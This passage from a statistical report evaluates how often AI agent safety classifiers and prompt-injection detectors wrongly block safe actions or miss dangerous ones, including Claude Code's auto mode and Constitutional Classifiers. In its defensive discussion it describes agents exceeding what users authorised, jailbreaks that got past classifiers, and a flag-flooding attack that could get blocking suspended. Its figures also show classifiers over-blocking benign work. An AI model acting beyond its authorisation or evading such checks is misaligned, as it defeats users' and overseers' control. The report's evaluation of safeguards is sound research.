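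Even an allowlist of every domain on the main public lists of popular sites would have covered only about 38% of the reported false positives. Users reported 97.7% of the misclassified domains only once, so fixing one mistake would rarely have prevented another.

### Auditing blocks and handling appeals

The company can also audit a random sample of blocks. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a malicious-domain detector in daily use and periodically examines random samples of 100 detections. Such an audit measures the share of flags that are wrong, not the FPR.

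Audits are most useful during an attack. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a day, and the detector flags 800 of those and 50 benign calls. The flag-rate bound is then 0.85%, far above the limit. If reviewers sample 100 of the 850 flags and find six wrong, the exact upper bound on the share of wrong flags is 11.5%. This corresponds to at most about 98 wrongful blocks, or an FPR of just under 0.1%.

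Appeals need a standard of evidence. At Palo Alto Networks, reviewers reject an appeal if they still have valid, reliable evidence of malicious activity. They accept it if they have no such evidence and find evidence that the domain is legitimate, and otherwise they use their judgement. About 38% of the reports in the study had no comment from the user, so an appeals process can't rely on users to explain their appeals. Appeals, like user confirmations, need a channel that injected text can't reach.

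If staff who write about security stop using the agent because it keeps blocking them, the number of blocks and the measured FPR fall while the harm continues, so the company should track how much each group uses the agent. An agent that tries the same blocked call five times produces five flags, which can inflate the count, so the company should record first attempts separately.

The detection rate may fall while the number of blocks stays the same, so counting blocks can't replace testing with new attacks. Berlin describes benign traffic as comparatively stable, but it can shift suddenly, for example when the company connects a new tool. Each new version of the detector can run in shadow mode on the same calls as the old one before replacing it.

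### When to switch blocking off

Before blocking begins, the company should decide what would make it stop blocking. At an FPR of 0.05%, it would expect 50 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 7 if calls are independent. If calls instead come in sessions of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between calls in the same session, the standard deviation is about 32. A day with 100 flags may then be chance, so a limit of 100 a day would cause too many false alarms.

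The company could suspend blocking after 200 flags in a day or 700 in a week. If a faulty update raised the FPR to 1%, it would reach the daily limit in under five hours, after about $1,600 in wrongful blocks. The weekly limit catches smaller increases. At an FPR of 0.12%, the company would reach it in about six days, while losing $160 a day. Blocking should also stop if tests with new attacks show that the detection rate is below break-even, which is 40% at an FPR of 0.05%.

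An attacker could exploit a rule based only on the number of flags. They could send a few hundred obvious attacks to make the company suspend blocking, then send the attack they cared about. When the number of flags reaches a limit, the system should therefore ask for approval of flagged calls instead of letting them through, while a reviewer checks a random sample. Blocking can resume if most of the sampled calls are attacks; otherwise, the detector returns to shadow mode until the company finds the cause of the false positives.

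## What published evaluations of AI safety classifiers support

Developers of AI safety classifiers usually publish rates, often with the number of examples tested but seldom with the number flagged. Readers can usually multiply the rate by the number of examples to get the number flagged, then calculate a confidence interval. It is harder to tell which traffic and which version of the classifier a rate describes.

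### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Anthropic measured the FPR of auto mode, Claude Code's permission system, on 10,000 tool calls that its employees had made. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of them. A slower second stage, which reasons about each flagged call, reduced the FPR to 0.4%, or about 40 calls. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54% and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.52%.

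If the calls were independent, the result is good evidence that auto mode wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 190 calls like these. But the calls came from working sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions there were. If there were 100 sessions of 100 calls, with a correlation of 0.1 between calls in the same session, the test would provide about as much information as 920 independent calls, and the upper bound on the false positive rate would be close to 1%.

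The rate also depends on which calls Anthropic counted. Built-in rules allow file reads, searches and edits inside the project without running the classifier. If half of the 10,000 calls were allowed this way, the FPR on the calls the classifier checked would be 0.8%.

At 0.4%, the company in the running example would wrongly block 400 calls a day, four times as many as it can tolerate. But if retries reduced the average cost of a wrongful block to $1.25, as in the earlier example, p* would rise to 0.64%, and even the upper bound of 0.52% would be low enough.

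There is less evidence on missed dangers. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode missed 17% of them. If Anthropic ran each case once, that is nine misses, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 8% to 30%. But Anthropic also says that the first stage missed 6.6%, which doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%). It may have averaged several runs or weighted the cases, so nine is a guess.

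Both rates may also be too favourable. Anthropic tuned the first stage on these 52 cases and also used them to compare versions of the classifier that saw more or less of the conversation. The set includes only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to leak sensitive data, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them. The exact confidence interval is about 4% to 7%, much narrower than for real cases. But it applies to generated attempts, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different originals they came from.

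### A stress test with a much higher rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent could touch, how far the effects might spread or how risky the action was. The tasks were deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up leftover files. Claude Code took 253 actions that would change something.

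BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, gives the overall counts. Together with the rates that Ji and colleagues report for the 160 actions the classifier judged, they imply this breakdown:

| | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier judged | 69 | 22 (31.9%) | 91 | 64 (70.3%) |
| File edits it never saw | 42 | 0 | 51 | 51 (100%) |
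| All actions | 111 | 22 (19.8%) | 142 | 115 (81.0%) |

The 22 wrongful blocks give a false positive rate of 19.8% if the denominator includes file edits that auto mode allows automatically, and 31.9% if it excludes them.

The exact 95% interval for 22 of 111 (19.8%) is 13% to 28%, so chance can't explain the gap between this rate and Anthropic's 0.4%. Anthropic sampled benign actions from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous. If 2% of the benign calls in Anthropic's sample had been as ambiguous as these, and auto mode had blocked 19.8% of them, those blocks alone would have produced the 0.4% rate. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference in missed dangerous actions, 81.0% in their test and 17% in Anthropic's, to a different workload.

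BestHub reports that the FPR also varied within the stress test, from 9.2% for low-risk prompts to 34.8% for high-risk ones, which is consistent with 6 false positives in 65 prompts and 16 in 46. An operator whose agents mostly restart live services should therefore expect more wrongful blocks than one whose agents tidy test files.

The stress test is good evidence that auto mode often blocks safe actions when the user's permission is unclear, but weak evidence for any exact rate. The 253 actions came from 128 prompts and only four kinds of task, so they were not independent. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled them, and humans checked some of the labels. Labels in ambiguous cases may be debatable, because people could reasonably disagree about whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server.

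### Safe twins of dangerous tasks

Another way to find wrongful blocks is to test a detector on pairs of tasks that look the same but only one of which causes harm. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 coding tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless tool code. A detector that reads only the request and command can't tell the twins apart, so it can catch the dangerous task only by also blocking the safe one.

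Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, records its effects, and uses a language model to check whether they fit the user's request. If the check fails, Caper undoes the command. Caper wrongly blocked one of the 102 safe twins (1.0%). If the twins are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 4.6%, but they come from only 13 original projects. If every twin from a project would get the same result, Caper failed on one project in 13, and the bound is 32%.

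The test therefore shows that observing a command's effects can separate cases that reading the command can't. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, and their results don't establish that Caper meets a limit anywhere near 0.1%. They also tested auto mode on these tasks, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so those results don't measure the system Anthropic sells.

### The evidence for making auto mode the default

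In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that new terminal sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283, so the false positive rate now affects many users who never chose automatic blocking.

Most of the new evidence concerns dangerous actions. In the study of 1,053 paid testers described earlier, the testers refused 143 dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 937. Both judged the same commands, so they should be compared on the cases where they disagreed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode's detection rate was 75 percentage points higher, give or take 3.

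Chance can't explain a result like this, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If 1,053 testers saw variants of 20 commands, the test measures how auto mode handles those 20, and the 87% to 91% interval for its detection rate is too narrow. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the actions in the stress test.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It gives no counts. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often either mode leads to harm.

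Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The announcement gives no FPR for the new version. A stricter classifier can easily have a higher FPR, so the earlier 0.4% may not apply to the version that became the default.

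At Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, auto mode denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as a sign that auto mode is working without slowing legitimate tasks. But a false positive rate of 0.4% alone would produce the same figure in sessions of about 26 calls, assuming independent errors. Someone would have to review a sample of the denials to learn whether auto mode was stopping dangerous actions or harmless ones.

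### An increase that was "not significant"

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful information from a model despite its safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations to test a version that looks for help with chemical weapons. This version raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, which is 19 more refusals. In its announcement of the results, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant.

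Whether that is correct depends on the test using the same conversations with and without the classifier. Sharma and colleagues describe a single set of 5,000, so it probably did. Their error bars, however, use the ordinary normal formula for a single rate. If the two refusal rates are treated as coming from separate samples of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points isn't significant when the model refuses more than about 0.8% of conversations without the classifier.

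When the same conversations are tested with and without the classifier, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the conversations whose outcome changed. If the classifier only added refusals, 19 conversations changed from answered to refused and none changed back. A split this one-sided would occur by chance about 4 times in a million. If the model wrote new responses each time, some conversations would also have changed from refused to answered by chance, but the increase would still be significant unless more than about 30 changed that way.

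The increase was therefore probably real. If the classifier only added refusals, the exact 95% interval for the increase is 0.23% to 0.59%. Almost all of the 19 conversations were probably benign, since few Claude.ai users ask for help with chemical weapons. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the 0.38% refusal rate and the extra computation had made the system less practical to deploy. Most of this team had also worked on the original at Anthropic, so the company came to treat the increase as a practical problem after first describing it as not significant.

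The 0.38% rate applies to one set of rules. An improved classifier, whose broader rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so chemistry students would receive a disproportionate share of the wrongful blocks.

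The guarded system blocked over 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts on ten questions, with a sampling error below one percentage point. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack the system in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels within a week, one of them with a jailbreak that worked on every question.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, so it is a slightly cautious estimate of the false positive rate.

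The paper doesn't give the volume of traffic. With a million independent queries and about 500 flags, the exact 95% interval would be roughly 0.046% to 0.055%, hardly wider than the rounding in the published figure. With only 10,000 queries, it would be 0.016% to 0.117%. A month of traffic to a popular model is probably far more than a million queries, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main problem.

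A bigger problem is that Anthropic compares two different measures when it describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop from the old system. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals per conversation for a classifier covering chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is a flag rate per query for a different set of rules. If a query is a single message and errors are independent, a conversation with eight queries would have a 0.4% chance of at least one flag, so the rate per conversation might not have dropped at all.

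Cunningham and colleagues also give production figures for four systems they built themselves, including their own version of the old design:

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that sees both sides of the conversation | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
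| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

By this comparison, the final system refuses about a third less traffic than the old design, not 87% less. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two intermediate systems but needs much less compute.

The first two systems' FPRs also carried over poorly from a test set to live traffic. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%.

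The final system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses per attack query, but that is not yet enough to call it the most robust. Even if it were no better than the old design, testers would have had about a 15% chance of finding so few weaknesses. That calculation treats attack queries as independent, which overstates the evidence that the final system is better.

### Claims about very low rates

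The lowest FPR that *PromptShield* reports for its detector is 0.05%, at which it caught 47.5% of attacks. That rate allows one false flag per 2,000 benign inputs, so a set of fewer than 2,000 couldn't measure it. Even 20,000 benign inputs would give only ten false flags, with an exact 95% interval of 0.024% to 0.092% for the FPR.

In the running example, the company's p* at a detection rate of 47.5% is 0.059%, just above the reported FPR. Because the two are so close, the company would need about 190,000 benign inputs, with 0.05% of them flagged, to bring the one-sided upper bound below p*. The *PromptShield* result is more useful for comparing detectors on the same data than for showing that this setting would justify automatic blocking on another organization's traffic.

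CloneGuard, an open-source security project, reports that its rules wrongly blocked 3.8% of 234 samples in one test. That percentage is consistent with nine samples, which gives an exact interval of about 1.8% to 7.2% and rules out an FPR near the company's limit. The project also reports setting other rules to block after they produced between zero and five flags in 208,127 sessions. If those sessions are independent and every flag is counted as false, the one-sided upper bounds are 0.0014% for a rule with no flags and 0.0051% for a rule with five.

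Choosing the rules with the fewest flags after seeing the results makes them look better than they are, but with this much data the effect is small. If the project had compared 100 rules, the Bonferroni correction would raise the bound on the false positive rate for a rule with no flags to only 0.0037%. A more serious problem is that a rule that never matches anything would also pass, so the project needs to test its rules on attacks to show that they are useful. The results are also self-reported, and the sessions may come from a few users who do similar work.

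### The evaluations side by side

The intervals in this table are two-sided exact binomial intervals unless marked as upper bounds, and all are calculated assuming independent examples. Counts marked "about" come from rounded percentages.

| What the evaluators measured | Count | 95% interval | Strongest supported claim | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: employees' calls wrongly blocked | about 40 of 10,000 | 0.29% to 0.54% | The FPR on such work was well below 1% | Calls cluster in sessions, and the classifier has changed |
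| Auto mode: real overeager actions missed | about 9 of 52 | 8% to 30% | It catches most actions of this kind | Anthropic tuned it on the same cases |
| Auto mode: synthetic data leaks missed | about 57 of 1,000 | 4% to 7% | It catches over 90% of generated attempts | Real attempts may differ |
| Auto mode: commands missed in the tester study | 116 of 1,053 | 9% to 13% | It blocks far more than the testers did | The number of different commands is unknown |
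| Stress test: safe actions wrongly blocked | 22 of 111 | 13% to 28% | Wrongful blocks are common when permission is unclear | Four kinds of task, with debatable labels |
| Caper: safe twins wrongly blocked | 1 of 102 | 0.02% to 5.3% | It can separate tasks that look identical | Only 13 original projects |
| Constitutional Classifiers: added refusals | about 19 of 5,000 | 0.23% to 0.59% | The classifier probably did increase refusals | The interval assumes that no refusal was reversed |
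| Its successor: queries flagged in shadow mode | 0.05%, volume unpublished | Unknown | The flag rate was low on one month's traffic | It isn't comparable with the earlier 0.38% |
| *PromptShield*: lowest FPR reported | 0.05% | 0.024% to 0.092% with 20,000 benign inputs | The detector still catches many attacks at a strict setting | Small changes in the FPR decide whether blocking pays |
| CloneGuard: samples wrongly blocked | about 9 of 234 | 1.8% to 7.2% | The FPR on such samples is above 1% | The samples may not resemble ordinary use |
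| CloneGuard: flags from rules set to block | 0 to 5 of 208,127 sessions | Upper bounds of 0.0014% to 0.0051% | Each rule rarely interrupts a session | The rules may catch few attacks |
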